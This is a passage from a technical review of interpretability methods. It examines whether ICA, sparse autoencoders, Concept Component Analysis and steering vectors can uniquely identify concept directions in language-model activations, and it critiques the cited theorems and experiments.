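The components ICA finds in real data are not fully independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measured the remaining dependence by averaging Sᵢ²Sⱼ² over all words, where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are a word's values on two components. The average is 1 if the components are independent and higher if they tend to be large for the same words.

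In 300-dimensional English word vectors, the average was 2.32 for the pair of components about DNA and acids, 2.00 for the pair about Greece and gods, and 0.99 for the pair about dishes and statesmen. The words that contributed most to the average usually belonged to both subjects, such as "ribose" for DNA and acids and "Demeter" for Greece and gods.

Oyama and colleagues then tested whether dependent components are related in meaning. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the top words of one component and asked which of two other components was more closely related. One was the component most dependent on the first, and the other came from the least dependent 30%. The model chose the most dependent component in 69% of cases and the less dependent one in 27%, and did not choose between them in the rest.

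These measurements show that independence fails systematically, but they probably understate how badly. In the French example, the average is 10 for gender and number but 0 for the mixtures that ICA returns, so anyone who examined only the components would miss the value of 10. Modest dependence between components is therefore weak evidence that the underlying concepts are nearly independent.

Oyama and colleagues treat the dependence that remains between components as information. They link the most dependent components in a tree, which groups, for example, "spacecraft", "aircraft" and "ship". The tree shows how the components are related, but it can't separate two concepts that are already mixed in one axis.

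### Finding correlated concepts from their effects

Leemann and colleagues avoid the assumption of independence by examining which parts of the input each concept affects, instead of how often concepts occur together. For example, in a picture of a bird, wing colour and leg colour affect different pixels, even if the two colours are strongly correlated across species.

Their first method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), works on a trained image encoder. It computes the gradient of each coordinate of the encoder's output, which shows how much each pixel influences that coordinate. It then searches for new coordinates whose gradients cover separate sets of pixels. The second method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), lets the sets overlap and requires only that the gradients be perpendicular.

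Leemann and colleagues prove that both methods recover the concepts, up to order and scale, whatever the distribution of their strengths, even if the strengths are correlated, Gaussian or both. The proofs assume that the encoder represents the concepts linearly and is unaffected by any change in the image that no concept could cause. IMA also requires the relative sizes of the concepts' effects to vary between images. Without this variation, it could not distinguish a division of the sky into left and right halves from a division into upper and lower halves.

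The methods worked on artificial images that satisfied these assumptions exactly. Leemann and colleagues then used pictures of simple 3D shapes with six known properties, and made two of the properties correlated. DMA gave the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of four encoder types and three property pairs.

However, ICA can outperform DMA when the properties are uncorrelated. Leemann and colleagues tested both methods on an image classifier and scored each from 0 to 1 by how closely its components matched the known properties one to one. Without correlations, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, ICA fell to between 0.31 and 0.41, while DMA scored between 0.39 and 0.44. DMA was more robust to the correlation, but even its best score was far from 1.

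Text is a harder case than images because several concepts often affect the same word. "Were" expresses both past tense and, usually, plural number, so tense and number don't affect separate parts of the input. Their gradients could still be perpendicular, as IMA requires, but Leemann and colleagues tested only image encoders.

### More concepts than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions. If a model uses superposition, it has more concepts than that. A plane with three concepts is enough to show what goes wrong. Let their writing directions be 60 degrees apart:

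a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, 0.87).

Each of the three concepts is active in 10% of texts, with a strength of ±√10, and this time they are fully independent. A reading direction for the first concept would have to be perpendicular to the writing directions of the other two, but the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is the zero vector, so no linear method can recover the three strengths. Kurtosis doesn't reveal the writing directions either, because the excess kurtosis is 3.5 along every direction in the plane. The axes ICA returns would depend on sampling noise and the random start.

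The data still contain the directions. About 90% of the nonzero activations have only one active concept, so a scatter plot would show three lines through the origin. Overcomplete ICA methods look for more directions than there are dimensions. A known result in statistics shows that the data determine all the writing directions if the strengths are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions are parallel.

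Recovering the strengths is harder. In the example, a₂ = a₁ + a₃, so an activation in which only the second concept is active can be identical to one in which only the first and third are. Overcomplete ICA can only determine which explanation is more probable. Here a single active concept is 18 times as likely as that particular pair, so choosing the more probable explanation would usually be right.

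Sparse coding replaces independence with the assumption that few concepts are active at once. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for a unique answer. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If

spark(D) > 2m,

then no activation has two different explanations that each use at most m directions. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, so the condition holds for m = 1 but not for m = 2.

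Real concepts can easily fail this condition. For example, the step from English to German is the sum of the steps from English to French and from French to German, so a dictionary that contains all three directions has a spark of at most 3, however many dimensions the space has. But the condition rules out ambiguity for every possible combination of concepts, so failing it means only that some activations are ambiguous, and those may be rare.

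All this assumes that the dictionary is known. When it isn't, as Klindt and colleagues describe, an algorithm typically alternates between finding sparse strengths for the current directions and adjusting the directions to fit those strengths. Under suitable conditions, the true dictionary is provably the right answer, but the search can stop at one of many worse local optima.

The conditions usually require directions to be far from parallel. Barez and colleagues think that strongly overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in large language models. One remedy they describe is to fine-tune the language model together with an SAE whose directions must be perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique explanation. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the resulting features may not be those of the original model.

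### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues' circle of weekdays is an example of a concept that takes up a plane. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced and equally common, that they together make up 1% of tokens, and that every other token lies at the centre of the circle. Every direction in the plane then has an excess kurtosis of 147, so ICA cannot use kurtosis to choose one axis over another.

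A component from this plane would still look convincing. If its axis passed through Tuesday, Tuesday would have the highest values, followed by Monday and Wednesday, and Friday and Saturday would have the lowest. An analyst might label it "early in the week". Another run could return an axis through Thursday, with equally high kurtosis and an equally plausible label.

The problem would show up in the measure that Oyama and colleagues used, the average product of the two squared coordinates. Its value here is 50, compared with 1 for independent components, and it stays at 50 however the axes are rotated, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent.

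Independent subspace analysis is a version of ICA for such cases. It divides the coordinates into groups and requires independence between groups but not within them. For the weekdays, it could identify the plane, which is all that the fourth-order statistics determine, and leave the axes within it unspecified. The analyst has to choose the group sizes or estimate them from the data, and groups that are too large would merge unrelated concepts.

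### Gaussian concepts and noise

A concept such as formality may have a nearly Gaussian distribution, because many choices of word and phrase each make a text slightly more or less formal. If sentiment is also nearly Gaussian, ICA can't separate the two.

The order of the text can supply the missing information. Formality tends to last for a whole document, while sentiment can change from one sentence to the next. Let ρᵢ be the correlation between concept i's strengths at neighbouring tokens. If different concepts are uncorrelated at neighbouring tokens as well as at the same one, the covariance between successive whitened activations is

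Cov(z_t, z_{t+1}) = Ã diag(ρ₁, …, ρₙ) Ãᵀ.

The columns of Ã are perpendicular, so they are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the matrix determines them if all the ρᵢ are different. This works for Gaussian strengths too. It fails for two concepts that persist equally long.

Everything that the linear model leaves out, such as thousands of weak concepts, has an effect similar to measurement noise in a brain scan, even though a language model produces the same activation every time it reads the same text. For example, two concepts might have writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and strengths of variance one, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 added to each coordinate. Whitening then equalises the combined variance of the concepts and noise, which leaves the concepts 75 degrees apart instead of 90. ICA considers only perpendicular axes after whitening, so it can't match both concepts.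 If it splits the error equally, it misses each by about 8 degrees.

If the analyst knows the noise covariance, they can correct for the noise by subtracting it from the total covariance before whitening. Gaussian noise has zero excess kurtosis, so it doesn't bias the search that follows. Brain imaging researchers can estimate noise by repeating a measurement, but this doesn't work for a language model because repeating a text produces an identical activation.

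### What repeated runs can and cannot detect

Several of these failures should make ICA unstable. The random start and the particular sample determine which axes ICA finds for the weekdays, the three concepts in a plane, or two Gaussian concepts. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found that only 118 of 300 components in English word vectors were stable.

Liu and Han found that some components in language model activations converged slowly or oscillated. This may have the same cause, since we would expect it when several axes are almost equally good, but a slow search has other possible causes.

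Repeating the analysis can't reveal the error in the French example. Kurtosis has clear maxima at the mixtures of gender and number, so with enough data every run will return those mixtures. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary but not sufficient for identifying a concept direction.

### Independence or sparsity?

In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues argued that ICA works in brain imaging because it finds sparse components, not independent ones. Their evidence came from artificial images, each with a box of active pixels on a background. FastICA and Infomax, another popular ICA algorithm, separated the images when the boxes were small but failed when they were larger. Both algorithms also did well on some images that were sparse but not independent.

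In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that the larger boxes had accidentally produced values with almost the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. They generated independent sources with the same distributions and added a case in which the active area filled most of the image. They also tested ICA-EBM, an algorithm that can adapt to more kinds of distribution.

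| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An error below 0.1 counts as good separation. FastICA did best on the images with the largest active area, which were the least sparse by the original definition. ICA-EBM succeeded every time. These results show that ICA does not require a small active area.

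Calhoun and colleagues made their sources independent, so their results don't show what ICA does when the sources are dependent. The very large boxes are sparse in another sense. Most pixels have similar values and a few differ greatly, so after subtracting the mean, most values are close to zero.

For rare concepts in text, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a concept that is usually zero is both sparse and far from Gaussian. They differ for a concept such as language in a collection that is half English and half French. Its strength is never zero, and its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. FastICA can find this concept because it accepts any departure from a Gaussian distribution, whereas a sparse code would have to use its direction for every text. In the French noun example, the distinction does not matter, because the mixtures are both sparser and more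 independent than the real concepts.

### Whether sparse autoencoders avoid these problems

SAEs can learn more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and their training doesn't require independence. But they can fail in the same way on French nouns. As in Smith's example of coloured shapes, an SAE may learn a direction for each combination of gender and number, such as "feminine plural". Training favours this because each noun then activates one feature instead of two.

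Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs trained on the same kind of data will nearly agree under four conditions:

- both rebuild the activations closely;
- directions that occur together in the data, even across two texts, are close to perpendicular;
- features occur in varied combinations, with no two always active together;
- the strengths within each combination vary enough.

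The third condition rules out the French example. The theorem also concerns agreement between SAEs, which is a weaker goal than finding the concepts a model uses.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs can learn the same dictionary but represent an activation with different features. For example, both could learn the three directions in the plane, yet one could represent an activation with a₂ and the other with a₁ and a₃. They therefore measured both the cosine between matched directions and the overlap between the sets of features active on the same input, which is 1 when the sets are identical.

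They compared a standard SAE with three modified versions. The first allows negative strengths, so one direction can represent both masculine and feminine. The second adds a penalty for overlap between directions that are active together, and the third adds a more powerful encoder. The artificial data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the real data came from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

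| SAE version | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Stronger encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the version with all three changes agreed almost perfectly with its retrained copy. On Pythia, it had the lowest agreement of the four versions, although it reconstructed the activations best. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem guarantees close agreement only when the reconstruction error is small, and the error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data.

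Other retraining experiments show partial agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M that differed only in the random seed. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

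How often features recur across training runs also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2. With an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features, 81% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. With the common TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active, 52% did at a similar number of active features. The older design explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. More training did not remove the instability in TopK SAEs, where the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

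These figures may overstate the agreement because both studies accept a cosine of 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concept directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so "feminine plural" would count as a match for both "feminine" and "plural".

Recurrence reflects something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features recurred across runs. In the trained model, removing the features that failed to recur harmed predictions far less than removing a quarter as many recurring features. Many of the non-recurring features responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for recurring features.

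To see how such instability could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features spread through 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This is the same ambiguity as in the weekday example.

It is less clear that this explains the real features. In GPT-2, the features that almost never recurred had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so some of the similarity between runs is due to size alone. The result is compatible with many small planes but doesn't show that they exist.

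To make runs more consistent, Gerasimov and colleagues also propose pooling the features from many runs, keeping those that recur most often and training briefly from there. The resulting SAEs were more consistent and explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. This would help two analysts agree, but it would also keep a combined "feminine plural" feature if every run had learned it.

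## What next-token prediction determines about concept directions

ICA and SAEs use only activations, but a language model's next-token probabilities are also evidence about its concept directions. Two models can give the same probabilities after every text and still have different vectors, because a linear change of coordinates can leave every prediction unchanged. If the two models can differ only by such a change, their predictions determine a good deal about their concept directions.

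### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that linear changes are the only freedom, provided the token vectors are varied enough. Suppose both models have d dimensions. One has context vectors λ(x) and token vectors γ(y), and the other has λ′(x) and γ′(y). The log ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is the same in both, so for every text x

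(γ(yᵢ) − γ(y₀))·λ(x) = (γ′(yᵢ) − γ′(y₀))·λ′(x).

Pick d tokens besides y₀, and let the d differences be the columns of matrices L and L′. The d equations become Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

λ(x) = Bλ′(x), with B = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀ.

B is the same for every text because L and L′ contain only token vectors. If the context vectors span the space, the token differences transform by B^(−T), which compensates for B.

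The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs at least 4,097 tokens to satisfy it, and real vocabularies are far larger. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked the condition in three Pythia models by searching for tokens whose differences were as independent as possible. The singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how strongly the differences cover each direction, came close to zero only in the last few dimensions.

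Those weak dimensions matter because two trained models never produce exactly the same probabilities. If the log ratios differ by 0.01, the context vectors can differ by 1 along a dimension whose singular value is 0.01.

Roeder and colleagues ran four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, reduced the vectors to between 16 and 768 principal components, and measured how well linear maps could align each pair of models. The last layers matched much better than three earlier layers did, which fits the theorem. But the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the four models differ in width and in their predictions. The smaller sets of components also cover only high-variance directions.

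### What equivalent models share

The invertible linear map B keeps parallel vectors parallel and turns a linear probe w for one model into a probe Bᵀw for the other. Defining a direction by the same word pairs in both models therefore gives corresponding directions, although the angles between directions may differ between the models. B gives every direction a counterpart, meaningful or not, so the theorem does not determine which directions represent concepts.

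ICA's component strengths don't depend on the coordinate system, so the theorem implies that running ICA on the final context vectors of two such models should give the same components, provided the texts are the same and every dimension is kept. PCA would generally give different components. Liu and Han scale each activation to length one, which weakens the guarantee for ICA because a vector's length depends on the coordinates.

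*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have different widths. If the token vectors of a three-dimensional model all have a third coordinate of zero, the third coordinate of a context vector has no effect on any score. One model could store the length of the text there and another the square of the length, and no linear map would relate the two.

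Marconato and colleagues project away whatever cannot affect a log ratio. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts that remain. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, equal to the rank of the table of log ratios with one row for each text and one column for each token.

Parallel differences survive only within these remaining parts. There, γ(queen) − γ(king) is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man) exactly when some nonzero number β satisfies

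log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = β log [P(woman | x) / P(man | x)] for every text x.

So anyone with access to the probabilities could test this kind of parallelism without looking inside the model.

Marconato and colleagues also consider questions added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" Suppose the context vector of the text plus the question is a linear function of the text's context vector, plus a constant, at least in the directions that separate the possible answers. A linear probe on the text's vector alone can then predict how the model would answer. If one model has this property, every model with the same predictions has it too, provided the property involves only the parts of the representations that affect predictions. The "all or none" in the paper's title refers to this result. The theorem doesn't show that any model has the property.

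Asking the model questions might help with concepts such as truthfulness, which no pair of tokens can define. But the probe would predict the model's answer to "Is that true?", and that answer could be wrong.

PCA plots of real models often show parallel differences. This is surprising if the parts that don't affect predictions can vary freely, because large distortions in those parts would dominate the variance. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small. Either the models happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or something about training or architecture favours solutions with small distortions.

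The theorem also requires the models to share a vocabulary, which models from different companies usually don't. Even models trained on the same text may learn different probabilities, because softmax cannot produce the exact zeros that real language contains and so neither model can match the data perfectly.

### Context vectors as log-probabilities of concepts

The earlier toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" suggests how a model's vectors relate to concepts, which comparing two models doesn't reveal. Its context vector (−1, −2) gave 27% of the probability to female words and 12% to French ones. The log-odds of female are ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1 and those of French are ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ −2, so the coordinates of the context vector are the log-odds of the two concepts.

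Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that something similar holds in general. They assume that a set of discrete concepts z = (z₁, …, zₙ) generates both the text x and the next token y, and that the text affects the next token only through the concepts. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. The theorem states that

λ(x) ≈ A s(x) + b,

where s(x) lists the log-probability of every value of every concept given the text, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector.

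The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives p(y|x) p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|z). Take logarithms and average over the concept settings that tend to go with token y, using the weights p(z|y):

log p(y|x) = E[log p(z|x)] + E[log p(y|z)] − E[log p(z|x,y)].

The first average is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with weights that depend only on the token. The second is a constant for each token, and the last is an unwanted remainder. As in the earlier proof, we subtract the same equation for y₀, collect the resulting equations for d tokens and invert L. This gives λ(x) as a linear function of log p(z|x), plus a constant and the remainder.

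Without the remainder, this is the result in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which involves one log-probability for every joint setting of the concepts. The newer theorem splits each joint log-probability into a sum over single concepts, so 27 binary concepts require 54 log-probabilities instead of 2²⁷.

Besides diversity, it needs two conditions:

- the text leaves almost no uncertainty about any of the concepts;
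- learning which of the chosen tokens comes next barely changes the probabilities of the concept settings, and the change must shrink as the text becomes more certain.

### Are the conditions realistic?

The assumption that concepts carry all the relevant information is strong even on its own. If a text gives a telephone number and then begins to repeat it, the next token depends on the earlier digits, so every digit would have to count as a concept.

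The assumption of near-certainty is harder to accept, because Jiang and colleagues' explanation of parallel differences depends on contexts like "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which does not specify the ruler's gender.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test for near-certainty about the 27 concepts from the LLaMA-2 experiments. In the larger Pythia models, the probes' uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits per concept, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. However, the probes were tested on the paired words themselves, and a word like "accepted" shows its tense. The theorem also requires near-certainty about all the concepts together. If 27 concepts each had 0.1 bits of independent uncertainty, the total would be 2.7 bits, equivalent to choosing among six or seven equally likely combinations of concept values.

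*I Predict Therefore I Am* presents a check as support for near-certainty about the concepts, but the result points against it. The check turned the outputs of 27 probes into a single distribution over the concepts and subtracted the largest probability from one. Near-certainty would make this figure close to zero, but it was above 0.747 for about 95% of inputs. The measure is poor in any case, because a text can be English, plural and in the past tense at once, and certainty about all three would still split the distribution three ways.

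The newer proof also has a gap. The lemma meant to eliminate the remainder is about averages of log p(z|x), which is the main term, but the remainder contains log p(z|x,y). As stated, the lemma would make the main term vanish.

A small example shows that the gap matters. Let gender be the only concept and "queen" and "king" the only tokens, and suppose female and male are equally common overall. If the words reveal gender perfectly, the log ratio of their probabilities equals the log-odds of female. If each word matches the gender only 90% of the time, the log ratio levels off:

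| Probability of female given the text | Log-odds of female | Log ratio, words always match | Log ratio, words match 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

The linear relation fails as the text makes the concept nearly certain, which is where the theorem is supposed to apply. Less informative tokens come closer to meeting the last condition but don't fix this. If the words match gender 51% of the time and the text makes the gender 99.9% certain, the theorem's main term is 0.138 and the true log ratio is 0.040. The error is small only because both quantities are small, and inverting L magnifies it again.

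Near-certainty about the next token doesn't guarantee that the joint probability of several concepts splits into a product of single-concept probabilities either. Suppose a text has a 98% chance of continuing with "king" and a 2% chance of continuing with "reine" (French for "queen"), which is only 0.14 bits of uncertainty. Female and French each have a probability of 2%, so treating them as independent gives "reine" a probability of 0.04%, fifty times too low. The product is close for the most likely combination of concepts but can be far off for the others, and the context vector has to encode the ratios between the probabilities of all the combinations.

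The formula is also exact under a different pair of assumptions. If each token reveals the value of every concept, the remainder disappears. If the concepts are also independent given the text, their joint log-probability is exactly the sum of their individual log-probabilities, however uncertain the text leaves them. The toy model meets both assumptions, but real tokens such as "the" reveal very little, so for language models the formula is better treated as a hypothesis than as a proved consequence of next-token training.

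*I Predict Therefore I Am* also reports tests on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. It computed concept directions from half of the word pairs and trained probes on the other half. Each probe's weights aligned much better with the direction for the same concept than with the directions for other concepts, and shuffling the labels removed this pattern. These results are more evidence that concepts are linear, but they don't test whether the values along those directions are log-probabilities.

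### Why this calls for unmixing but not for plain ICA

The formula has the same form as ICA's model, a fixed matrix times a list of strengths. If the formula holds, an analyst should look for a linear way to undo the mixing, but the strengths violate ICA's assumptions.

The probabilities of a concept's values must sum to one, so their logarithms cannot be independent. If the log-probability of "female" is −0.01, that of "male" must be about −4.6. For a binary concept this problem has a simple solution. In the theorem, the columns of A for one concept always sum to zero, because each column records how a token changes the probability of one value, and those changes cancel. The two columns for gender are therefore opposites, and together they contribute

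(log p(female | x) − log p(male | x)) a,

which is a single direction a multiplied by the log-odds. A concept with k values contributes k − 1 such log ratios, which ICA has no reason to find independent.

Even if every concept is binary, ICA still faces its usual obstacles, because the theorem allows dependent concepts and more concepts than dimensions.

### Concept Component Analysis

Liu and colleagues propose Concept Component Analysis (ConCA), which relies on sparsity instead of independence. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder:

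u = R(W₁λ(x) + b₁), reconstruction = W₂u + b₂.

The entries of u are meant to be log-probabilities. R is a normalisation step intended to limit overfitting. It replaces the nonlinear function that an SAE uses to set most features to zero.

In an SAE, a value of zero means that a feature is absent, but a log-probability of zero means that a concept value is certain. ConCA therefore applies its sparsity penalty to the probabilities. Training minimises

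squared reconstruction error + α Σ g(uᵢ),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and g stands in for the exponential function, which is numerically unstable. The preferred version uses g(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ), known as SoftPlus. It is close to eᵘ when u is very negative but grows much more slowly when u is positive.

The penalty doesn't follow from the theorem as neatly as this suggests. The true probabilities of each concept's values sum to one, so over all concepts they sum to the number of concepts. A penalty computed from the true probabilities would therefore be the same for every text and could not favour sparsity. Sparsity makes more sense if each feature represents the presence of a concept and no feature represents its absence, but then the features are closer to log-odds.

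The most successful normalisation, LayerNorm, also rescales the features separately for each text, so the encoder is no longer strictly linear. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that uniquely recovering individual concepts remains an open problem, because nobody knows whether A meets the conditions for sparse recovery.

### How ConCA compares with sparse autoencoders

Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and several kinds of SAE on the final context vectors of five models, using 200 million tokens of text and 32,768 features. One of the SAEs, P-anneal, has a sparsity penalty that changes during training. For each of the 27 concepts, they trained a linear probe on the word pairs and used its output as an estimate of the concept's log-odds. They matched each concept with a different feature to maximize the average correlation between the features and these estimates.

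| Average correlation with probes | ConCA with LayerNorm | P-anneal SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

ConCA had the highest correlation in every model. It also reconstructed the vectors better than P-anneal in the Pythia models, but in Gemma and Qwen its error was about twice as large.

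The comparison favours ConCA for reasons that have little to do with concepts. A probe's output is a linear function of the context vector, and so are ConCA's features, apart from the normalisation. Most SAE features are exactly zero on any given word, so they can't follow a graded value. ConCA also has more features that vary from word to word, so the search has more candidates.

Searching so many features produces high correlations by chance. With 50 word pairs, the best of 32,768 random features would typically have a correlation of about 0.4. With the four pairs for pronoun⇒possessive, it would be about 0.97. The SAEs in *I Predict Therefore I Am* scored between 0.91 and 0.995 on that concept. Random directions with the same normalisation would be a useful control.

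Two of Liu and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the explanation. On Pythia-70M, the correlation barely changed with the strength of the sparsity penalty. The theory also prescribes an exponential, but when they limited the activations to keep the true exponential stable, it gave a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for SoftPlus. ConCA's advantage may come more from dense features and normalisation than from sparse probabilities.

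Liu and colleagues added 23 concepts, such as toxicity and truthfulness, and ConCA again did better than the SAEs. Their word pairs include "earth"/"flat-earth" for truth and "doctor"/"wizard" for reality, and the words in each of these pairs differ in much more than one concept.

In a more practical test, Liu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features for 113 datasets, with 4 to 128 labelled examples each. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its lead was clearer on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language. A classifier can do well even if its features don't match single concepts. The comparisons also did not include ICA.

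### The final layer and the middle layers

Like the theorems of Park and colleagues, these concern only the final context vector, whereas Liu and Han fitted ICA to every layer.

Equal predictions constrain the middle layers much less. If the later layers were flexible enough, an engineer could transform a middle layer's vectors in a nonlinear but reversible way and reverse the transformation in the next layer, without changing any prediction. Real transformers are less flexible because each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream, but no theorem here quantifies how much less.

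*I Predict Therefore I Am* notes that some linear structure found in middle layers weakens or changes before the output. A concept can therefore have a clear direction in a middle layer and a different one, or none, in the final context vector. Anyone applying the log-probability formula to a middle layer would first have to show that the layers above it act almost linearly on the concept.

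## Whether a model's behaviour singles out one direction

When adding a vector to the activations of a language model with fixed weights makes its answers polite, people who steer models often call that vector "the" politeness direction. The name implies that only vectors pointing in that direction would have this effect, which seeing one vector work can't establish. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions would have the same effect.

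### The argument from ignored directions

Steering adds αv to the activation at one layer, where v is the steering vector and α its strength. If α is small, the scores of the possible next tokens change by about αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each score responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. The argument has three steps:

1. The later layers ignore some direction v₀, so Jv₀ = 0.
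2. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ changes the outputs exactly as v does.
3. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors with different directions have the same effect, and the outputs can't reveal which of them represents politeness.

The algebra is correct, but the first step assumes that J maps some direction to zero. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension, so it has far more rows than columns and need not have such a direction. GPT-2 does have one, out of 768. Each of its layers begins by subtracting the average of the activation's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate never affects the output. Llama and Qwen models omit this subtraction.

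A direction that has no effect on a model's output for one text may affect it for another. Just before computing the scores, Llama and Qwen rescale the final activation to a standard length, so a small change along the activation's own direction has no effect. That direction differs from text to text. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for every text, which requires v₀ to have no effect for any text. However, their proof uses the Jacobian for a single text. They illustrate the general case with a made-up example in which the same 896 of 4,096 dimensions have no effect for any prompt.

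In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured this sensitivity in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. For a typical text, it was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions, but those directions changed with the text. For 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that best promoted the concept's words in each text. In early layers, a concept's best directions in two texts were nearly perpendicular. They were more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most models.

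Some directions seem to matter little across many texts. Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivity over texts and restricted linear probes to the 128 most sensitive directions. The probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while their median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. So an ordinary probe contains parts that help detect a concept but do little to control it. This supports an approximate version of the argument, in which many vectors have similar effects, but it doesn't show that any vectors are exactly equivalent.

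Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument re-expresses the model's weights in new coordinates. As in the earlier toy model, an invertible change of coordinates A leaves the outputs the same if the weights compensate, but the steering vector v becomes Av. This doesn't provide a second politeness vector for a frozen model, because adding Av without changing the weights generally has a different effect from adding v. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that only the argument from ignored directions applies to frozen models.

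### What the experiments measured

The first version of the paper tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For formality, politeness and humour, Venkatesh and Kurapath wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a polite and a rude reply, and averaged the differences between the paired prompts' activations at a middle layer to get a vector v. They then compared v with v + u, where u was a random unit vector perpendicular to v. They used word-based rules to score the answers to 100 other prompts from 0 to 1.

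Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible.

| Average over ten random vectors | Qwen: d between v and v + u | Llama: d between v and v + u | Qwen: effect of u alone, relative to v | Llama: effect of u alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.075 | 0.096 | 100.4% | 96.8% |
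| Politeness | 0.092 | 0.085 | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Humour | 0.072 | 0.119 | 100.5% | 95.9% |

With 100 answers on each side, chance alone would give an average d of about 0.11 even if the two vectors were identical. The scores therefore show no difference between v and v + u.

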